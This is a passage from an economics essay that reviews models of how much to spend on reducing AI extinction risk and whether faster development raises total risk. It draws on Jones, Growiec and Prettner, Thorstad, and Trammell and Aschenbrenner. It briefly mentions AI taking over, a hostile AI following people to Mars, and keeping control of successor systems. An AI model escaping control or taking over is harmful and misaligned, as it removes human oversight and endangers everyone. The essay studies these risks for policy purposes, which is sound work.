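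If we correct the units and nothing else, the best level of safety spending is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is 4.9 percent of GDP. In the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending is worth only about 42 cents. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. The best level is 2.7 percent of GDP at a risk of 3 percent, 8.3 percent at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so someone who believes the survey can still argue for very large spending. But the argument no longer works for a 1 percent risk unless safety spending is more effective than he assumes or future generations count.

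### A danger that doesn't come all at once

In Jones's model, the danger comes at one moment and survivors are safe from AI afterwards. If a risk of 1 percent a year remained instead, surviving the first danger would be worth about 14 percent less to someone with 30 years left to live.

A persistent hazard can also make safety spending more valuable, if the spending has lasting effects. A hazard of 1 percent a year for 30 years leaves a 74 percent chance of survival. A programme that halves the hazard for ten years raises this to 78 percent, and one that produces knowledge that halves it for all 30 years raises it to 86 percent. A model with a single risk can't represent the difference between a safety measure that needs continued funding, such as monitoring AI systems, and a discovery that makes all later systems safer.

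### How long to run a dangerous AI

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g for each year it runs but carries a constant extinction hazard λ. The planner chooses the number of years, T, and then switches it off. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger come immediately, so the planner maximises

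$$e^{-\lambda T}\,u(c_0 e^{gT}).$$

Running the AI for one more year brings extra consumption worth g·u′(c)c and an expected loss of λ·u(c). The planner should therefore stop when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\lambda}.$$

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

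| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent instead, the right-hand side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both hazard rates to illustrate the trade-off.

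With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57 percent. Utility also has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. In this model, nobody with those preferences should accept more than a 14 percent chance of extinction in exchange for any amount of wealth.

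People with different incomes should therefore disagree about whether to run the AI, even if they agree on how dangerous it is. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. They would want to run the AI at a hazard of 2 percent, while the average American would not.

The model in *The AI Dilemma* exaggerates the case for taking risks, because in it consumption never grows without the AI. Tom Houlden's extension of the model for the Effective Altruism Forum adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and spreads the danger over time. In one case, this shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

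### If AI also makes people live longer

Jones finds that people with a γ of 2 or 3 should accept a one-time extinction risk of 2 percent or less in exchange for growth of 10 percent a year. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, someone with a γ of 3 should accept a risk of about 25 percent.

Suppose people die at a rate of 1 percent a year and discount the future by another 1 percent. The rest of a life is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing. If AI halves the death rate, this rises to 1/0.015, or 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 25 percent, even if AI makes them no richer. γ has no effect on this calculation, because extra years don't become less valuable the way extra consumption does.

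Jones finds that giving future generations full weight doesn't overturn this, because they would live longer too. That assumes they would never get the same medical advances without AI. If ordinary research would halve the death rate within a century anyway, AI would lengthen the lives of only the next few generations, while extinction would eliminate all future generations. A planner who counts distant generations should then accept a risk much lower than 25 percent, although a person who cares only about their own life might still accept 25 percent.

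### Why one model accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches much more cautious conclusions. Its planner chooses between a safe world with annual growth of 1.75 percent and one in which AI takes over and growth rises to 30 percent, but with some chance of immediate extinction. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. With γ = 1, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45 percent. With γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent, and with γ = 2 it is about 0.001 percent.

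Much of this fall comes from the level of consumption at which Growiec and Prettner assume life has zero value. Their results imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of present consumption, or roughly a dollar a year. With a level this low, the value of a year of life rises enormously as γ rises, whereas Jones adjusts his utility function to keep it at 6 years of consumption. The last column of the table repeats Growiec and Prettner's calculation with Jones's 6 years.

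| γ | Risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner | Value of a year of life they imply, in years of consumption | Risk accepted if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

No one behaves as though a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, so the tiny limits on acceptable risk are weak evidence against developing AI. When the value of life stays at 6, the acceptable risk still falls as γ rises, but by much less.

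Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that rises with consumption towards a ceiling. The planner accepts a ceiling of up to 1.7 percent a year with γ = 1, but only 0.009 percent with γ = 1.5. Faster growth is less attractive here than with a one-time risk because it makes the hazard rise sooner.

If society can't stop AI, it still has to decide how much to spend on making it safe. With γ = 1, where the zero point distorts the answer less, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Even after this cut, 30 percent growth would return consumption to its original level in about seven years. The 87.5 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how good the future is in their model, and is little guide to what people could pay before the growth arrives.

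### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Arguments for preventing extinction often rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this is a poor basis for public policy. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue that the danger to people alive today already gives governments good reason to spend far more on prevention.

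Toby Ord estimates that the next century carries a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly over the century, the risk is 1.85 percent a decade, which gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

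Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this for ten years at 7 percent leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

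These are cautious choices for the value of life and the discount rate. But most of the money would go to protection against pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. The spending as a whole can pass the test even if one part is a waste of money, so the result doesn't show how much a government should spend on AI. On the same valuation, the AI spending would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, to pay for itself.

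The assumption that the danger is spread evenly over the century also matters more for AI than for nuclear war. If most of the AI danger comes in the next decade, the benefit of acting now is larger than calculated. If it comes in the 2080s, money spent on today's systems may achieve very little.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that evaluates each project to avert a disaster separately can spend too much, even if every project passes its own cost-benefit test. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed this in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), for disasters that permanently lower consumption but leave survivors.

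Suppose γ is 2 and society faces two such dangers. It would give up 20 percent of its consumption forever to remove either one while the other remained, and removing each costs 18 percent, so either project is worth doing on its own. But once society has removed one danger, it expects a richer future, where extra consumption is worth less. Removing the other is then worth only 16.7 percent, less than it costs, so society should pay for one project and accept the remaining danger.

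The general rule comes from adding up the benefits and multiplying the costs. With γ = 2, if removing danger i is worth a share wᵢ of consumption on its own and costs a share τᵢ, society should choose the set of dangers that maximises

$$\frac{1+\sum_i \frac{w_i}{1-w_i}}{\prod_i \frac{1}{1-\tau_i}}.$$

For small dangers with cheap remedies, this gives nearly the same answer as testing each project separately. The difference matters when the projects would take up a large part of the economy, as safety spending does in Jones's results.

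Extinction risks can interact in the opposite way. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing extinction, and the rate of pure time preference is also 1 percent per year. The future is then worth 33 years of present wellbeing. Removing one risk raises this to 50 years, and removing both raises it to 100. Protection against AI is therefore worth three times as much if something else prevents the pandemics, because people are more likely to be alive to benefit.

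### How much risk a dollar removes

All these calculations need an estimate of how much spending lowers the risk, and nobody has a good one. In the conference slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari put two question marks over the step where Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01. It was fairly clear what people were paying for during the pandemic, but Lashkari asks what an investment in AI safety would buy.

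Jones presents an effectiveness of 0.01 as a cautious minimum, but in his own model effectiveness falls towards zero as spending does. In the baseline, it reaches 0.01 only when society spends about 0.3 percent of GDP on safety. At a tenth of that spending, a 1 percent increase lowers the risk by only about 0.001 percent of its level. Small budgets can still be worthwhile, since the first dollars remove the most risk per dollar, but a government can't use the simple formula to decide how far to raise a small budget.

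Shulman and Thornley's estimate of how much risk each dollar removes is far higher than Jones's. Their $400 billion package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $4 trillion per point. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, at a cost of $112 trillion per point. This 28-fold difference is the main reason their package passes a cost-benefit test and his baseline, with the units corrected, does not. Neither figure comes from data. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

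Lashkari also doubts that society can choose safety spending separately from the speed of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the danger affect both. Requiring months of testing delays the benefits of AI as well as the risks, so society gives up more than the testers' salaries. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably can also make them more profitable and speed up their adoption. Some safety spending could therefore reduce risk less than it appears to, or even increase it.

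We can calculate how effective a safety programme must be to justify its cost without guessing how effective it is. If extinction would kill 330 million Americans and each life is worth $10 million, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $33 trillion to Americans alone. Spending $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it removes about 3 chances in 10 million. Jones says $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that spending would have to remove 0.03 percentage points, or 3 percent of a 1 percent risk. That seems achievable, though his own baseline curve implies a reduction of only 0.012 points. The evidence for spending a few billion dollars is much stronger than for spending several percent of GDP.

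### Why firms spend less than a planner would

A company has less reason than a planner to spend on safety, because it counts mainly its own losses rather than everyone who might die. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If each life is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $330 billion to Americans. To the owners of a company worth $1 trillion, the same reduction in the chance of losing the whole company is worth $100 million. The owners may also care about their own lives and other people's, but those concerns would have to raise the measure's value to them 3,300-fold to match its value to Americans.

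Competition adds to the problem. If the company expects to win a $1 trillion market by building artificial general intelligence first, a delay that lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point costs it $10 billion. It would reject a safety measure that caused such a delay even though the measure was worth 33 times as much to the public.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of this race, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so the resulting AI is more dangerous.

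The model also has a critical market size. Firms in a market below that size expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence, while firms in a larger market race even though they expect to lose by succeeding. Racing can still make sense for each firm because staying out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe that a rival causes. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

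A government therefore can't assume that a subsidy will make AI safer, because firms may spend it on developing AI faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves to safety, and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. But mergers would also concentrate power over the technology, which could itself be dangerous. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would also make faster development more expensive.

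### When to spend a fixed budget

A foundation with a fixed sum for AI safety has to decide whether to spend it now or invest it and spend more later. Suppose each dollar removes the same small share of all the hazard that remains once the work is finished, and the work takes ℓ years. If money grows at a rate r and R(t) is the cumulative hazard remaining after year t, a dollar held until year t does good in proportion to

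$$e^{rt}\,R(t+\ell).$$

If the foundation waits another year, its money grows by a proportion r, but the hazard that the money can still reduce shrinks by a proportion λ(t + ℓ)/R(t + ℓ). The foundation should wait as long as r is larger than this second proportion.

Suppose the foundation earns a 5 percent annual return and its work takes three years. Each of the three hazard paths from earlier carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, either in the first ten years, spread evenly over 50 years, or in years 41 to 50. On the early path, the foundation should spend everything now, because if it waited a year, it could no longer affect 14 percent of the hazard it can affect today. On the even path, it should wait until year 27. On the late path, it should wait until year 37, so that the work is finished when the danger begins.

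In practice, nobody knows the year of the peak, and spending too late is much worse than spending too early. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the danger will come too soon for new work to help, each year of waiting loses 10 percent of the expected benefit and earns only a 5 percent return. Safety research also can't absorb a large budget in one year, because training researchers takes time. Both are reasons to start spending well before the most likely year of the peak.

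Toby Ord discussed this choice in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Work done shortly before a danger arrives is usually better aimed, because people know more about it by then. A researcher in 2000 could hardly have tested defences against language models that didn't exist yet. But Ord argued that some kinds of work are best done early, such as changing the direction of a young field, learning skills, and recruiting people who will do more work later. A foundation that expects risk to peak late might therefore pay for training and new institutions now and save money for tests on the systems that turn out to be dangerous.

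In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled how quickly AI safety funders should spend their money. In the model, funders divide their capital among research, influence and investment without knowing when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and up to 35 percent in some cases, compared with at most 3 percent at the time. The result depends heavily on when people expect AGI, and many forecasts have moved earlier since then, which strengthens the case for spending sooner.

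Current spending is hard to measure because AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their safety work. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites estimates of $50 million spent in 2020 and about 400 people working on AI safety in 2022. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field for several years, estimated in 2025 that the number of people had grown to about 1,100, including 600 in technical research. If each costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the total is about $330 million. The true figure could be several times higher, especially if it includes security and routine testing at the large companies.

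Even $1 billion of safety spending would be about 0.004 percent of American GDP and a hundredth of the sum that Jones considers easy to justify. Five technology firms are forecast to spend about $755 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or roughly $1 billion every half day. Raising safety spending from $330 million to $3.3 billion a year would be worthwhile, counting only the benefits to Americans, if the extra money lowered the probability of extinction by about one in a million each year.

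## Whether the danger is temporary, and whether faster development raises total risk

Lowering this year's risk is worth more if the danger will soon pass than if people must survive the same danger every year afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that if the danger never passes, the value of reducing it now doesn't depend on how high the risk is.

### When every century is equally dangerous

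Suppose each century that people survive is worth v, and each carries the same probability r of an unrecoverable catastrophe. The first century counts with probability 1 − r, the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

With a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth 4 centuries. With a risk of 2 percent, it is worth 49.

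Now suppose a government cuts the risk by a fraction f, but only in this century. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survivors will have had the century itself, worth v, and will face the same prospects that we face today, worth V. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, the government removes more of it by halving it, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century's value.

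Thorstad argues against the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because the future could be so long. Many people who believe this also think the risk is high, but if the high risk continues, the two beliefs conflict because civilisation probably won't last long. His result doesn't undermine the case for the safety spending in the previous section, which mostly benefits people already alive. A century with 8 billion people contains 800 billion years of life, so even a small fraction of v is worth a lot.

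The result also assumes that the cut in risk lasts only one century. If a discovery halved the risk in every century, the future would be worth 9 centuries instead of 4 when r starts at 20 percent, and 99 instead of 49 when it starts at 2 percent. If the value of successive centuries rose from v to 2v to 3v and so on, a one-century cut would be worth fv/r. In both cases, safety work is less valuable when the risk is high, the opposite of what most people expect.

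### If the danger passes

The answer is very different if the risk will fall. Suppose this is the only dangerous century and every later one carries a small risk q. Surviving this century is then worth v/q, and cutting its risk r by a fraction f is worth fv × r/q. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, depending on how long the danger lasts.

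| Centuries of 20% risk, including this one | Gain if later risk is 1% a century | Gain if later risk is 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 | 0.88v | 8.3v |
| 10 | 0.36v | 2.8v |
| 20 | 0.13v | 0.39v |
| All of them | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The gain is up to 200 times as large as in the constant-risk case, but only if the risk falls soon and by a large amount. If the risk fell only to 9.5 percent next century, the level implied by Stern's extinction rate, and stayed there, the gain would be 0.21v, about twice the gain in the constant-risk case.

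Even a small chance that the danger will pass can matter. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to the best case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, should put the gain at 0.3v, three times Thorstad's figure. His conclusion therefore requires considerable confidence that the risk will not fall in this way. But many people would rightly hesitate to act on a valuation that rests mostly on a 1 percent chance of a very long future.

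### The case for a time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have made similar claims. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner summarise the shared view, technology has raised the risk of catastrophe, and civilisation will either secure its safety in this period or perish. This view gives safety work astronomical value only if the hazard is high now, falls to a very low level within a few centuries if people survive, and then stays low for a very long time.

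The first premise has the most support, since nobody could have destroyed civilisation before nuclear weapons existed. But evidence that the hazard has risen is not evidence that it will fall, and extrapolating from the past trend would suggest that it will keep rising. Thorstad complains that defenders of the hypothesis have mostly asserted the second premise without arguing for it.

Humanity has acquired dangerous abilities faster than it has learned to handle them, but Sagan and Ord both hope that it will become wise enough to do so. A more mature civilisation might build institutions that keep the risk low. Thorstad replies that this doesn't explain what the wisdom would consist of, or why it would develop quickly enough and reduce the risk by the huge factor the argument requires. Countries with nuclear weapons still rely on threatening each other eighty years after the weapons were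 invented.

Some also hope that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Thorstad objects that settlement protects against asteroids and other disasters that strike one planet, but much less against the dangers that worry people most. A hostile AI could follow people to Mars, and infected travellers could carry a pathogen there. Settlements that could survive without supplies from Earth may also come too late.

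AI itself could also end the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that still does what they intend, would probably help humanity survive other risky technologies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its model counts no danger after AI surpasses top human experts, because a system still under control could help align its successors. This could reduce the hazard within years instead of centuries, but it assumes that people also keep control of every later system, including those built by careless or malicious developers.

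The remaining defence of the hypothesis that the danger is temporary is that richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this the best argument for the hypothesis, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have developed it furthest, and they use it to ask whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

### Adding up the hazard by level of technology

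Trammell and Aschenbrenner start without any safety policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and technology always advances. To find the total hazard, they add it up over levels of technology instead of years. If technology advances at a speed Ȧ, it takes dA/Ȧ years to cross a small step dA, so the cumulative hazard is

$$H = \int_0^\infty \lambda(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\lambda(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

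Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress means less time at each level and therefore less total hazard, provided the total is finite.

Suppose technology passes through five stages with hazards of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent a year, and is safe after that. If each stage lasts 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.44 and the probability of catastrophe is 36 percent. If each lasts 10 years, the probability is 20 percent. Over the first 30 years, however, the probability is higher on the fast path (15 percent) than on the slow one (7 percent), because the fast path reaches the dangerous stages sooner. A forecast that stops at a fixed date can therefore show that faster development raises risk even when it lowers the total risk.

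Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then never falls and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and resetting the world enough times would presumably end in disaster.

If no level of technology is ever safe enough, the total hazard over time is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any steady speed of development. Accelerating can't make it more likely, but can make it happen sooner. A society that stays at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year can expect to last 10,000 years. If it advances quickly to a level where the hazard is permanently 1 percent a year, it can expect to last little more than 100 years. Anyone who values the extra years has a reason to go slowly, even though the probability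 of surviving forever is zero on both paths.

### A planner who buys more safety

So far, nothing guarantees that the hazard will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce it. Technology allows consumption of up to A, and the planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume, so C = Ax. The rest goes on safety, either as direct spending or as income lost when governments ban risky activities. The hazard is

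$$\lambda = \bar\lambda A^\alpha x^\beta,$$

where α and β are positive. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, which means that if people kept their consumption constant and put every gain from technology into safety, the hazard would fall.

Raising x by 1 percent increases consumption by 1 percent and the hazard by β percent. If W is the value of the rest of the future, the planner should balance the benefit, u′(C)C, against the cost, βλW. In the standard utility function u′(C)C equals C^(1−γ), so

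$$\lambda = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta W}.$$

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so W eventually stops growing and the hazard falls as people get richer. Doubling consumption halves the hazard if γ = 2, but consumption must quadruple to halve it if γ = 1.5.

In a poor society, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner sacrifices none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that economists use to describe pollution in industrialising countries. The hazard eventually falls even if the planner cares little about distant generations, though impatience delays the fall.

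Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. Most estimates of γ are above 1, but they come from how people save, work and invest, and the model applies them to societies far richer than any that exist.

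In an illustrative simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises to about 0.18 percent over the next 25 years and then declines. The probability of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points, as would a modest safety measure that lowered the hazard by 2.6 percent at every date.

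The simulation also implies that people give up a growing share of their potential consumption. In the long run, the fraction they enjoy halves about every 58 years, although consumption itself still grows by 0.8 percent a year. Even with this sacrifice, the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. Its decline also depends on sustained growth. The hazard eventually falls in proportion to A^(−0.2), where A is the level of technology. If growth slowed until A rose only as a power of time, that power would have to exceed 5 for there to be any chance of surviving indefinitely.

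### How the model changed

Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft modeled a different source of danger. It divided the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector, and the danger rose with total consumption and fell with total safety production. If a 1 percent increase in both raised the danger, it would keep growing in a society that kept the same share of its workers in safety, but the society could reverse the rise by moving workers and scientists into safety as it grew richer. If the danger grew too quickly with the size of the economy, and research yielded too little, nothing could prevent a catastrophe.

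*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the draft's counterintuitive result that, although larger economies are more dangerous each year, faster growth can shorten the dangerous period before people become rich enough to prioritise safety. Aschenbrenner made the same case to a wider audience in *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress, arguing that stagnation is the risky choice.

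Thorstad objected that the draft treats consumption as the cause of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Consuming less might reduce carbon emissions, but it wouldn't stop someone from engineering a pathogen. Without the link to consumption, the draft gives little reason to expect wealth to make people safe.

In the current model, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers Thorstad's objection. The change removes the assumption he criticised, but the model still assumes that giving up consumption can offset the danger from any new technology. That seems reasonable for a laboratory or a power station, which a government can close, but less so for knowledge that anyone can copy, such as the weights of an AI model or the recipe for a pathogen. Once such knowledge spreads, people might have to give up a great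 deal of consumption to reduce the hazard at all.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk until it reaches that rate, after which people have to choose between more consumption and less risk.

### When faster progress raises the total

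All of this concerns state risk, which accumulates with time. Transition risk can be independent of speed. Suppose developing a technology requires ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6 percent whether the experiments take one year or ten, and the only way to avoid it is to stop before finishing.

Speed does matter if experiments are more dangerous when they happen together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the pace of progress, Ȧ, raised to a power ζ. Faster progress also shortens the period of danger, so the total hazard varies with Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the period, which doubles the total hazard. Experiments could be more dangerous together if regulators can test only a few systems at once, or if people need experience with one system to make the next one safe.

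With both kinds of risk, there is a best speed. Let the yearly hazard be h + ks^ζ, where s is the pace, h the state part and ks^ζ the transition part. The hazard per unit of progress is

$$\frac{h}{s} + ks^{\zeta-1},$$

which is lowest when h = (ζ − 1)ks^ζ. With ζ = 2, the two parts should be equal. If the state part is 0.1 percent a year and the transition part is 0.4 percent at today's pace, society should halve its pace, which lowers the total by a fifth. If the transition part is only 0.025 percent, society should double its pace instead. The best speed is never zero as long as there is some state risk, a point from the December 2025 version that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes.

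A good safety policy can make fast development less dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a threshold of 5 in their simulation. This result depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works this way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

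Acceleration can also fail because safety doesn't speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a hazard of λ = A·x, where x now stands for safeguards that improve on a fixed schedule, x = (1 + t)^(−2). These might be laws or international institutions that take time to mature. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the cumulative hazard is

$$\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

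when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. The table scales the hazard down to a tenth of theirs to make the numbers easier to compare.

| Growth of technology (k) | Cumulative hazard | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

In this model, stagnation is the safest choice because the safeguards keep improving even when technology does not. The opposite was true in the earlier model because everything that affected the hazard changed at the same speed.

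Poor policy is perhaps the most serious problem. In comments on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Buck Shlegeris endorses Carl Shulman's criticism that the draft treats safety policy as a decision made by the whole world together. In practice, competing governments and companies make these decisions.

The result still holds under some policy failures. If governments valued the future at a tenth of its true worth, the hazard at each level of technology would eventually be about six times as high under the simulation's parameters. That would greatly reduce the chance of survival, but the hazard would still fall as wealth rose, and faster growth would still lower total risk.

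Acceleration is harder to justify when policy lags behind technology. Suppose governments always choose the right precautions for the technology of ten years earlier. With the same parameters, growth at a rate g multiplies the hazard at each level of technology by e^(12g), while the time spent at that level is proportional to 1/g. Total risk is lowest when technology grows by about 8 percent a year. At the 30 percent growth that some economists associate with advanced AI, it is nearly twice as high as at 2 percent. A ten-year policy delay is therefore no reason to slow ordinary growth, but it could be a good reason to avoid an AI-driven growth explosion.

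### Speeding up AI alone

Some commentators have read the paper as a case for faster AI. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", and 2PM argues that slowing technology usually raises the chance that civilisation fails. The model doesn't support the first claim, because its main result is about what happens when everything that affects the hazard speeds up. Speeding up AI alone brings its dangers forward without doing the same for laws, institutions or defences against pathogens. In the model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the model isn't an argument against regulation either.

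Faster AI development could still reduce total risk if advanced AI ended other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and a successful transition to advanced AI would remove them. Reaching it a year earlier avoids about 0.1 percentage points of risk. But if AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and losing a year of preparation raises this to 10.2 percent, moving faster increases total risk. The case for speed is stronger if the other dangers are larger or if preparation achieves little.

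Whether faster development raises total risk therefore depends largely on whether safety research can keep up. Comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cite two reasons to doubt that it can. Wei Dai has argued that safe artificial general intelligence is harder to build than the unsafe kind and receives less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that work on unsafe systems is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. Both arguments imply that general economic growth would help unsafe work more than safe work, because it supplies more researchers and computers. Neither Dai nor Yudkowsky measured the difference, and AI systems that can do safety research could narrow it.

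*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines the case where safety knowledge accumulates with calendar time. As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of research at the usual level multiplies later hazards by 0.36. Quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. If an 18-month takeoff took nine months instead, researchers would end with half as much knowledge, and the final system would be about 2.2 times as dangerous per month. The shorter exposure would roughly offset this for state risk at that stage, but transition risk would more than double because the same advance would take place with less protection.

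Slowing down has no such benefit if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. In ten versions of the model where the research works, similar rules lower the probability by 15 to 71 points. These figures depend on assumed hazards, but with any positive state risk, slowing down would raise the probability if safety research were useless. The value of slowing or pausing AI depends on what people learn in the extra time.

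Trammell and Aschenbrenner's wealth effect offers little protection during a takeoff lasting 18 months. People become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, but in their simulation this takes generations. An 18-month takeoff could make the world much richer before governments had changed any laws. Governments that expected a valuable future might become more cautious in advance, but only if they could act together.

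A government can follow Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to delay dangerous technologies and advance those that reduce risk, such as vaccines and methods for controlling AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this can work better than changing the pace of research as a whole, and they support safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. Slowing the development of the most capable AI systems may fit that description today. It will fit less well if AI comes to do most of the world's research, because slowing AI would then also slow the development of vaccines and other defences.

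## When to wait, pause or cap the risk

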